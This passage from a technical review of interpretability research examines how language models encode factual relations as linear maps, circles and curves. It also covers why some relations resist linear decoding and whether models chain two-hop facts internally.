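An LRE needs only a hidden state as input, so researchers can apply it to any token at any layer. Hernandez and colleagues call this use the attribute lens. Unlike the logit lens, it decodes the most likely object for a chosen relation from the hidden state. On the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", about a US senator who had played basketball, the lens for sports gives "basketball" and the lens for universities gives "Princeton", although the prompt mentions neither.

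The researchers then tested whether the attribute lens could recover a fact while the model was stating a falsehood. They used 11,891 prompts that repeated a false claim, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, twice before asking the model to complete it a third time. Another 11,891 stated the claim once and told the model to repeat it exactly. The model would have answered correctly without the false claim, but with it, the true answer was the top prediction in only 2% of the repetition prompts and 3% of the instruction prompts. The lens, applied to the model's hidden state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% and 63% of cases, which suggests that this state often still encoded the true answer.

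The contrast is smaller if the top three predictions count. On the repetition prompts, the true answer was among the model's own top three 41% of the time, compared with 71% for the lens. The researchers tested only facts they knew the model could recall. The test doesn't show whether the lens can detect a falsehood that a model produces without a misleading prompt, and the lens can't correct a false belief that the model learned in training.

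### How much the scores depend on the method

An LRE might score low even on a linear relation, because averaging eight Jacobians may be a poor way to find the best map. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared the LRE with a trained linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used properties of whole sentences, such as tense or truthfulness, and trained the probe to reproduce the model's probabilities for the possible answers. For tense and truthfulness, the probe's agreement with the model was about 0.9 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect. The LRE came close for truthfulness but not for tense, and it was slow to compute and sensitive to β. But the probe learned from thousands of sentences and chose among at most 20 answers, and the two methods used different prompts. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about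 relations such as company CEO, which has hundreds of possible answers.

Other studies fitted maps to ordinary factual relations with more data. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted its maps by regression on three quarters of the available pairs for 28 relations. In four models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, average faithfulness on the remaining pairs was between 53% and 56%. A map can look faithful by repeating one default token, but always giving the most common answer would have scored only about 20%. The averages are close to the 59% that Hernandez and colleagues found in GPT-J, although the relations and models differ.

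Ravfogel and colleagues trained affine probes to predict the output layer's vector for the answer instead of the final hidden state. They used Wikipedia facts that the models knew, and scored the probes against the true answer. In three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the correct token ranked first for 53% to 55% of facts, compared with 14% to 18% for guessing the most common answer. Several methods therefore show a substantial linear signal in newer models, but none recovers every fact.

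Scoring only the first token can also inflate faithfulness. The 69 universities in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues have only 37 distinct first tokens in GPT-J, because so many names begin with "University". OLMo 3 7B's first token is "University" for 54 of the 91 people in that relation, so a map can match it for those people without encoding where anyone studied. Rohweder and colleagues initially found 100% faithfulness for the years in which US presidents were born and elected. The tokenizer had separated the space before each year into its own token, and the map and the model both predicted that space. After correction, the scores were 74% and 79%. Shared first tokens can't explain why maps fail on some relations. The names of people's fathers also often share a first token, which should make matching easier, yet faithfulness for that relation is only 7%.

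The tests also leave out facts that the model gets wrong. Hernandez and colleagues measured faithfulness only on the pairs that GPT-J answered correctly, which were about half of the total. Even among known facts, the map may work best for prominent subjects. In an experiment by Rohweder and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B knew the capitals of all 22 countries. The map recovered 7 of the 9 capitals for countries in the original dataset, but only 5 of the 13 for countries that the researchers had added, which appear less often in text. For Morocco, it gave "Paris".

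GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and dates from 2021. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the method to Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, and Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness in seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models are small by 2026 standards, so it is uncertain how well the results describe the most capable models.

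## Why are some relations linear and others not?

In OLMo 3 7B, affine maps were faithful for most countries' capitals but for very few people's fathers. A country normally has one capital and a person has one father, so the logical form of the two relations can't explain the gap. Some researchers look for the cause in the training data, and others in what the subject's hidden state contains before the prompt names a relation.

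### How often the training data mention both

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether relations become linear when subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. They studied GPT-J and two earlier OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training data are public. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often each subject (such as "France") appeared in the same stretch of text as its object ("Paris"). For the OLMo models, they could reconstruct the training batches and count these co-occurrences up to each of eight points in training.

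The main measure of each map was its causality, the success rate of edits made with it. Faithfulness can be misleadingly high early in training, when a model gives the same token for nearly everything. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object co-occurred, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average causality exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo model. A relation that passed the threshold after only 41 billion of about 2 trillion tokens was already very likely to have a good map, so the count seems to matter more than the stage of training.

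A model can also complete a relation correctly without having a good linear map for it. Given a few examples, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. These stars and constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The star names may have helped, since some, such as "rho01 Cnc", contain the standard abbreviation for the constellation, in this case Cancer.

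Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the maps to estimate how often a term had appeared in training. They fitted the estimator on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. For 65% of objects, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for an estimator that used only the model's confidence and accuracy. Individual estimates could still be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

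The study did not alter the training data, so something correlated with frequency could be the real cause. One candidate is how accurately the model retrieves the facts. McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025), in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, report that linear maps generalise better when retrieval is accurate and when the entities are similar in meaning. The second finding fits how an LRE works, because slopes measured at a few subjects should hold best for similar subjects.

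### How readily the subject suggests the answer

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a relation is linear when its answer is salient, meaning that the subject readily brings it to mind. To measure salience, they built a readout called the entity lens, which never sees the relation. (It adapts the Jacobian lens, which averages a model's slopes over text of many kinds.)

They put entities into the prompt "[entity] is known for" and take the state s at the entity's last token, always after layer 17 of OLMo 3 7B. They also compute the Jacobian J_i at each of eight reference entities of the same type, such as eight other countries. The simpler version of the lens is

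EL(s) = mean of J_i s

This resembles an LRE without its constant b. The output layer turns the result into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The researchers then ask the model a specific question, such as what the country's capital is, and find its answer's rank.

A contrastive version uses J_i(s − s_i) instead, which removes whatever the entity shares with the reference entities. For Russia, it should favour "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe". But it can also remove the answer when the reference entities share it. For 61 native French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when none of the eight reference people spoke French, and 665 when all eight did. With the simpler version, the rank stayed between 55 and 82.

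Across 28 relations, the contrastive score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 and the simpler score at 0.77. The table gives the contrastive scores as ranks, along with how often the right answer appeared when the model generated open-ended text about the subject, which is a separate check on salience.

| Relation in OLMo 3 7B | Faithfulness | Median rank of answer in the lens | Answer appears in free text | Subjects per answer |
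|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to sport | 95% | 17 | 69% | 64 |
| City to country | 89% | 3 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Country to capital | 88% | 7 | 29% | 1.0 |
| Landmark to country | 80% | 49 | 56% | 9.2 |
| Company to headquarters | 54% | 17,000 | 23% | 4.1 |
| Star to constellation | 47% | 3,200 | 48% | 12 |
| Country to currency | 40% | 31,000 | 20% | 1.3 |
| Person to father | 7% | 5,100 | 11% | 1.0 |
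| Company to CEO | 5% | 32,000 | not measured | 1.0 |

The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out one type of subject at a time, so the 11 relations (out of 28) whose subjects are people do not account for it. The correlation also changed little when they controlled for how common the answer tokens are.

The lens is less reliable in other models. Across seven models, the contrastive score's correlation with faithfulness ranged from 0.43 to 0.74. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better than either version of the entity lens. The correlation also depended on the wording of the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, adding a line break before the entity raised it from 0.34 to 0.66, apparently because the model produces unusually large hidden states at the first position.

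Salience also predicts much less about single facts. Within a relation, the correlation between how highly the lens ranks a subject's answer and how well the map works for that subject ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24.

### Too many answers, and the wrong Thommessen

Salience can't be the only factor, even in explaining differences between relations. The lens ranks the names of fathers higher than the locations of company headquarters, yet the maps for fathers are far less faithful. Rohweder and colleagues attribute such exceptions to the number of possible answers. Fathers, mothers and CEOs all score lower than the lens predicts, and these relations have hundreds of possible answers, each correct for about one subject. The gender suggested by a name and the continent of a landmark score higher than predicted. People aren't known chiefly for their gender, but a map can do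 well with a weak signal when there are only two possible answers.

Rohweder and colleagues blame the weak results for single facts partly on the dataset. Some subjects share a name with something better known. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the lens gives "whistlebl" as its top token, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens include "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit a rabbi called Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens returns "machining", since CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. In such cases the hidden state may represent the wrong entity, and if it does, a low score is not evidence about the relation. They recommend checking which entity each model associates with a name, and scoring complete answers instead of only their first tokens.

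### Frequency against salience

Rohweder and colleagues also tested frequency directly by counting the documents in OLMo 3's training data that contain each subject and object. The number of documents that mention both correlated with faithfulness at 0.46, well below the lens's correlation. The object's frequency alone correlated more strongly, at 0.57, while the subject's frequency barely correlated, at 0.14.

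This does not refute Merullo and colleagues, who studied older models, predicted causality instead of faithfulness, and counted co-occurrences within stretches of training text instead of whole documents. The two explanations may describe the same process at different stages. If "Paris" and "France" often appear together in training text, "Paris" could become one of the words the model associates with France. Neither paper compares relations whose answers are equally salient but differ in co-occurrence, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

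### Properties that several relations share

Frequency and salience both treat relations one at a time. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* instead compares the maps with each other, by applying the map for each of 47 relations to the subjects of all the others. If each map captured only its own relation, it should fail everywhere else. Most maps did work best on their own relation, but several scored above 70% on a different one. (The paper scores maps against the true answer and calls this faithfulness, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for agreement with the model.)

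To study the overlaps, the researchers assembled 79 relations, many deliberately similar. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, each scoring about 65% on the others' subjects. The occupation map even did better on characteristics than the map built for them. Relations that have country in common formed another group. Some overlaps were superficial. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. The researchers conclude that the maps mostly extract coarse properties, such as country or gender.

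Shared properties would also make the maps compressible. For GPT-J, 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. The researchers replaced them with one small network that shortens the subject's state to a few numbers, combines them with a short code for the relation, and expands the result to full length. If the shortened subject, relation and object have lengths p, q and r, the simplest version needs

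4,096(p + q + r) + pqr

numbers. With lengths of 100, 8 and 100, that is about 932,000.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher on average than the 47 Jacobian maps, which scored 41%, but the networks learned from the true answers, while each Jacobian map used only eight examples. On subjects held back from training in the larger dataset, the networks averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer. The original 47 relations overlap little, yet compressing them together still worked better than compressing each matrix separately, so overlap between relations is not the only reason for the compression.

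The networks could rarely produce a map for a relation missing from their training, and succeeded only when training had included a relation so similar that its map would have worked anyway. The exception was arithmetic, where a network trained on operations such as "plus 6" and "times 9" produced maps for new operations that averaged 96% accuracy. Arithmetic relations form a regular series, which may be what the network needs to produce maps for the missing ones.

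### Does a relation decoder decode a relation?

If a map only extracts a property of the subject, "relation decoder" may be the wrong name for it. The interchangeable gender maps are inconclusive, because one could count them as a single relation, gender-of, applied to several kinds of subject. The overlap between "city in country" and "birthplace suggested by a name" is stronger evidence, because being located in a country and being born in one are different relations, yet a map that extracts any associated country could work for both. Such a map could not distinguish where someone was born from where they live.

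A fair test needs two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer, but different correct answers. Capital and largest city meet this condition, and Rohweder and colleagues found in an experiment on 22 countries that the constant b largely determined which city the map produced. They ran the same exchange on 24 athletes, with maps for each athlete's sport and position. Each map gave 21 correct answers with the other relation's matrix, about as many as with its own (22 for sport and 19 for position). But "hockey" and "goalkeeper" are different kinds of answer, so b might specify only the kind of word to produce here.

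They also replaced the matrix in each map with the entity lens, which contains no information about the relation. The number of correct sports hardly changed, from 22 to 21, but correct capitals fell from 12 to 7 and correct largest cities from 12 to 4. The matrix for a country relation therefore supplies something that a general readout of the country does not. The father and mother relations would allow a stricter test, since they share 748 subjects and every answer is a person's name, but their maps almost never produce the right name, so exchanging their parts would reveal nothing.

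"Relation decoder" is therefore a reasonable name for some complete affine maps, including the one for capitals. The matrix alone seems to extract attributes of the subject that are useful for several relations, at least when the subject is an entity. This may not be true for word forms, because there the matrix can often decode the relation without b.

### Disputes over measurement

A relation's score depends on the measure. Lu and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the map's output and the true object's state, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Their score is how much the map improves this similarity over leaving the subject's state unchanged. Star to constellation scores 0.92, almost the same as landmark to country at 0.94. In OLMo 3 7B, the faithfulness of these relations is 47% and 80% respectively. The results come from different models, but the measures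 also differ, because a map's output can point towards constellations in general and still rank the wrong one first. Over 28 relations, however, the cosine score correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90, so the two measures usually agree.

Valer and colleagues argue for a stricter criterion than the top answer. They measure how far their probe's probabilities for the allowed answers are from the model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

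Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where p is the model's probability for answer y and q is the probe's. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model gives "past" 0.8 and "present" 0.2 while the probe gives 0.6 and 0.4, the top answers match but the divergence is about 0.09. When the probe read the tense of a sentence from the final layer, the divergence was about 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Gemma 2 2B.

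Linearity depended on the model, the layer and the phrasing. When the question was which language a sentence was in, the probe's agreement with the model's top answer was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma, where 1 is perfect agreement. In Llama, the probe could read language and tense from early layers, while its agreement on subjectivity and truthfulness peaked in the middle layers. Writing the language question in Spanish or Italian instead of English or Chinese lowered the agreement in Gemma by 12.5 points on average. Changing the answers for truthfulness from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid" made little difference in Llama, but a substantial one in Gemma's early layers.

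A linear readout can also reproduce a model's mistakes. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, it did slightly worse than always choosing the more common label would, but the probe still matched its answers at 0.88. Gemma gave nearly the same answer for every sentence. An affine map can reproduce a constant answer by setting W to zero and b to that answer, so a good match for Gemma would mean very little.

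Hernandez and colleagues did not find a linear encoding of the object's output vector, the row of the output layer that scores the object's first token. Ravfogel and colleagues dispute this result. They tested probes for this vector on five models and five kinds of entity, and scored each probe by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct token, so always ranking it first gives 1 and always ranking it second gives 0.5. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films. For people, the starting embeddings already gave 0.44, which suggests that enrichment strengthens a signal partly present in them.

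The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Hernandez and colleagues estimated slopes from a few examples, while Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on many more pairs and scored only the direction of its output, not its length. When they penalised squared error instead, the probe's outputs shrank. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their evidence from pretrained models as correlational.

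Better methods still don't find a good linear approximation for every relation. *TensorLens* (2026) approximates the whole transformer with a multilinear formula, which matched the model better than the Jacobian method did. But both methods were close to random guessing on the typical age of people in an occupation.

### Would an equally good model have the same linear relations?

Linearity might also be an accident of how one network arranges its internal values. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) ask what two models must have in common if they give identical next-token probabilities after every possible text.

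Two models that give every token the same score can still have different internal vectors. A model scores a token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state and the token's output vector. If the state is (2, 1) and the output vector is (3, 4), the score is 10. Doubling the first entry of every state and halving the first entry of every output vector changes these vectors to (4, 1) and (1.5, 4), but the score is still 10. More generally, one can multiply every state by an invertible matrix M and keep the scores the same by adjusting the output vectors.

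Such a change preserves linear relations. Suppose that in the first model the state after subject and relation, o, is an affine function of the state after the subject alone, so that o = Ws + b. In the second model, these states are Ms and Mo, and

Mo = (MWM⁻¹)(Ms) + Mb

which is also affine. Marconato and colleagues extend the argument to models whose hidden states have different sizes. Any part of a state that never affects the output can vary freely between models, so the theorem covers only linear relations that lie in the parts that do. Under that condition, either all models with the same predictions have the linear relation or none of them do.

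If the theorem applied to real models, the linearity of a relation would follow from the model's predictions. That would fit an explanation based on training data, since the data shape the predictions. But two trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem doesn't show that similar predictions lead to similar structure. It also concerns states after the final layer, whereas most LREs start from a middle layer. Finally, it doesn't explain why the capital-city relation is linear and the father relation is not.

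### A possible cost of linearity

An affine map produces an output for any input, including the state of a subject that the model has never encountered. Lu and colleagues suggest that this makes hallucination more likely for linear relations, because the model can easily produce a plausible object even when it has no fact to retrieve. Non-linear relations don't offer this shortcut, and the model may be more likely to answer "I don't know".

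To test this, they invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about them. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination, such as placing the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States or the invented star "Bolo-03459" in Scorpius. The more linear the relation, the more often the models answered instead of refusing, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. In larger models, the correlation was 0.90 with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 with 123 billion.

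For real subjects, the answers models gave were more accurate when the relation was more linear, but their wrong answers were also more plausible. When asked who developed the "iISO flash shoe", a camera part, one model answered Nike, which is a real company. For the father relation, which is less linear, a model gave "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, although no publicly known person has that name.

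The number of possible answers could produce the same pattern, since a country is easier to guess than the name of a CEO. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped predict hallucination after they controlled for simple statistics of the answers, but they could not fully separate the two factors. They also did not intervene on the hidden states. A direct test would take an invented subject, change the part of the hidden state that the map uses, and check whether the model refuses more often.

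## What other shapes can a relation take inside a model?

A model has to learn each country's capital as a separate fact, but one rule for "three months after" covers all twelve months, which repeat in a fixed order. Models arrange the vectors for months, numbers and other ordered concepts in circles and curves, which no single direction can describe. Separate tests are needed to show whether a model uses these shapes to compute the relation.

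### Months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. When they plotted one group of similar directions together, the months appeared in calendar order around a circle.

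On an ideal circle, month number m sits at an angle of 30m degrees. November, month 11, is at 330 degrees, which is the point (0.87, −0.5). "Three months after" is a rotation by 90 degrees, given by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix sends November to (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees, the position of February, and it works for every other month too. Adding a fixed vector would only shift the whole circle. If the months were on a line, at positions 1 to 12, adding 3 to November would give 14, where there is no month.

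To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125. They then moved the hidden state at the month's token to a different month's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state, so the circle carries most of the information about the month that later layers use. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 10 of the 144 questions correctly, so having the circle is not enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

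This experiment shows that the models read the month from the circle. It doesn't show that they rotate it.

### Numbers on several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the hidden state for a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and a position on each of four circles. The circles have periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a sits at

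(cos(360° × a/T), sin(360° × a/T))

The researchers call this shape a helix because it both circles and advances. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 27 + 15, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 252 and 180 degrees. They total 432 degrees, which is the same as 72 degrees, the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 54 degrees, and their total of 151.2 degrees is the position of 42.

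For the causal test, the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number and patched in the nine-quantity approximation of the original number's state. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer and compared the increase with that from patching in the whole state. The table also shows a baseline that keeps the nine directions along which the states vary most, regardless of what those directions represent. Each figure comes from the layer where the patch worked best.

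| Task in GPT-J | Share of the full effect, helix | Share of the full effect, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

The helix explains addition and subtraction well. On the other three tasks it does worse than the baseline, so the hidden states probably contain further structure that those tasks use. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

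cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

### A circle that the model doesn't rotate

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months using the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, rather than on a circle with period 12. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

The timing is one piece of evidence. The MLP layer at layer 18 combines the month and the number of months at the final token, but probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. Patching gave more direct evidence. The researchers located a small part of the hidden state that carries the result and swapped only that part between prompts. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers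 such questions. Moving it from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these swaps gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high, and none produced a month. For month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still gave the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time.

28 neurons, or 0.2% of the MLP layer, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting the rest of the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and none has a period of 12. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2, which track whether the sum is odd or even, moved probability from the right month to the months next to it.

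These results are compatible with the earlier intervention, because moving the state around the circle changes which month goes into the sum, whatever the model does next. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward steps, and they did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February.

### Three senses of "non-linear"

Engels and colleagues call the month circle a non-linear feature in a narrow sense, because it takes up two dimensions and no single direction puts the months in order. The circle still lies in a flat plane, and rotating it is a linear map because a rotation is multiplication by a matrix. An affine readout can also identify the month. For example, the dot product with February's own position is larger for February than for any other month.

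A non-linear map can't be written as multiplying by a matrix and adding a fixed vector. Converting a sum to a month is an example, because the model has to subtract 12 from 14 but leave 2 unchanged. Whether a map is linear can also depend on what its inputs are. "Three months after" is linear on the circle, but if the number of months is also an input, the map is non-linear because the formula for cos(a + b) multiplies values from one input by values from the other. The relations for which affine maps failed, such as company CEO, may also require non-linear maps, though a failed fit doesn't show what the model does instead.

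A map can also be linear within each type of subject but not across types, just as |x| is linear on either side of zero but not across it. In GPT-J, the numbers from 0 to 99 vary almost linearly along the main direction of variation, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100. A readout fitted to two-digit numbers might therefore fail on three-digit ones. The change can also be gradual. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved representations in which the direction a probe needs rotates as the value changes. An affine map fitted to a narrow range of values could therefore look accurate but fail outside that range.

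### Where the shapes come from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other, allowing for how common each one is, depends almost entirely on the time between them. As a formula,

P_ij = P_i P_j C(d_ij)

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j close together, P_i P_j is what chance alone would give, and C depends only on their distance in time, d_ij. Moving every month forward by the same amount leaves C unchanged, which is the symmetry in the title.

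Word vectors compress a table of such co-occurrences by keeping its strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the table has this symmetry and the concept is cyclic, the patterns are waves. A month at angle θ gets the vector

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, ...)

The first two entries trace a circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it. When C falls off exponentially, a case the researchers solve exactly, a₂ can be about half of a₁ and a₃ about a third. Moving forward three months turns the first pair of entries by 90 degrees, the second by 180 and the third by 270. The relation is then a set of rotations, which is how Sun and colleagues represented relations in knowledge graphs.

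Concepts that don't repeat in a cycle produce other shapes. Historical years form an open, rippled curve, and places form a curved sheet from which a linear probe can read latitude and longitude. Researchers have found the predicted shapes in word vectors and in the hidden states of large language models.

They also deleted every co-occurrence of two months from a table built from English Wikipedia. The months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so their co-occurrences with the months are enough to recover the months' order. Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that analogies such as king and queen also still hold after a similar deletion. The proofs apply to word vectors, though, and they predict how a model arranges concepts, not how it computes with them.

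### Orders, grids and hierarchies

If a model represents ages along a curve, "five years older" is a step along that curve, and the direction of the step depends on the starting age. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether following the curve matters. Using weekdays, months, letters and ages, they moved hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B from one value to another, either along a fitted curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the values in between, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Moving in a straight line made the answer jump and produced outputs that were, on average, 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those produced along the curve. The method also worked on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words that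 the model had learned only from a sequence in its prompt.

A smooth curve can pass through the seven weekdays even if the points between them mean nothing. Engels and colleagues had suggested that these points might represent the time of day, since "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times move the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", move it about as far as clock times do. The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the state halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

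Gupta and colleagues also repeated Wurgaft and colleagues' steering at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output then changed in steps, staying nearly constant around each day and switching quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour.

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* compared candidate shapes for several time-related features and found circles, lines and clusters. Hierarchies, such as the one linking spaniels to dogs and dogs to animals, also leave a geometric pattern, but Karkada and colleagues say their theory doesn't yet account for it.

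### One curve or many features?

The findings on weekdays support an objection to this way of describing models. A circle of days could be seven linear features, one for each day, with similar directions for neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues try to rule this out with a definition that counts a shape as a single feature only if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Seven separate day features would fail this definition, but real data satisfy it only to a degree.

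The objection is harder to settle for a quantity with many values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires counting the characters in the line so far. Using a sparse dictionary, they found ten features for the count, each active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. The ten features reproduce this curve closely, so both descriptions fit the same hidden states.

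Gurnee and colleagues reply that the curve gives a simpler account of the computation. To find how much room is left, the model compares the count with the line width, each of which has its own curve. An attention head compares two vectors by their dot product, which is largest for points on a circle when their angles match. Some heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the match is best when a particular number of characters remains. Several heads with different rotations together give a precise estimate. Unlike in the month problems, the model computes this relation by rotation. Describing the same process with separate features means listing many interactions between pairs of them, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". But the geometric description is hard to produce unless researchers already know which quantity to look for.

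A list of separate features also doesn't show their order, which is a drawback for reading relations out of a model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that autoencoders often scatter one curve across many overlapping features, some of them redundant. They propose looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, and treating each group as one object. They also describe the term "manifold", the usual name for these curved shapes, as partly convention and partly hope, because it isn't yet known whether real hidden states meet the mathematical definition.

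## Can a model chain one relation after another?

A model could complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in two steps, by working out internally that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas. Researchers call each step a hop. The model could also go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", since the two names often appear together in text about Texas. Both routes give the same answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one the model used.

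### Looking for the intermediate result

In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate result is Stevie Wonder. They compared each prompt with versions whose description did not refer to the intermediate result. The model's hidden state usually encoded that result more strongly when the description referred to it, and this happened more often in larger models. There was weaker evidence that models then used the result for the second hop, which in this example is finding Wonder's mother, and that evidence did not grow with model size. For some types of relation, though, models showed signs of both hops on more than 80% of prompts.

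In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran and colleagues proposed a reason why models fail at the second hop. They found that models identify the intermediate entity in early layers and only then begin the second hop. A transformer runs through its layers once, so if the layers that store the name of Stevie Wonder's mother have already run, the model can't use them for the second hop. To test this, the researchers copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, so that the states passed through the layers in between again. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one of these patches produced the right answer. The researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question, so the figure shows how often the model's weights could produce the answer, not how often a fixed pair of layers would work.

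### The Dallas example as an attribution graph

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the Dallas example through Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used an attribution graph, which maps how parts of the network contribute to one output on one prompt. To build it, they replaced the MLP layers with a trained substitute made of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and error terms for whatever the substitute misses. Each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. The researchers then removed weak nodes and grouped similar features by hand.

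Unlike a knowledge graph, whose edges are relations such as capital-of, an attribution graph has edges that represent contributions within a single computation.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital features then activated features that favour the output "Austin". The graph also contained a direct edge from Dallas to the Austin features, so the model used both the direct route and the route through Texas at once.

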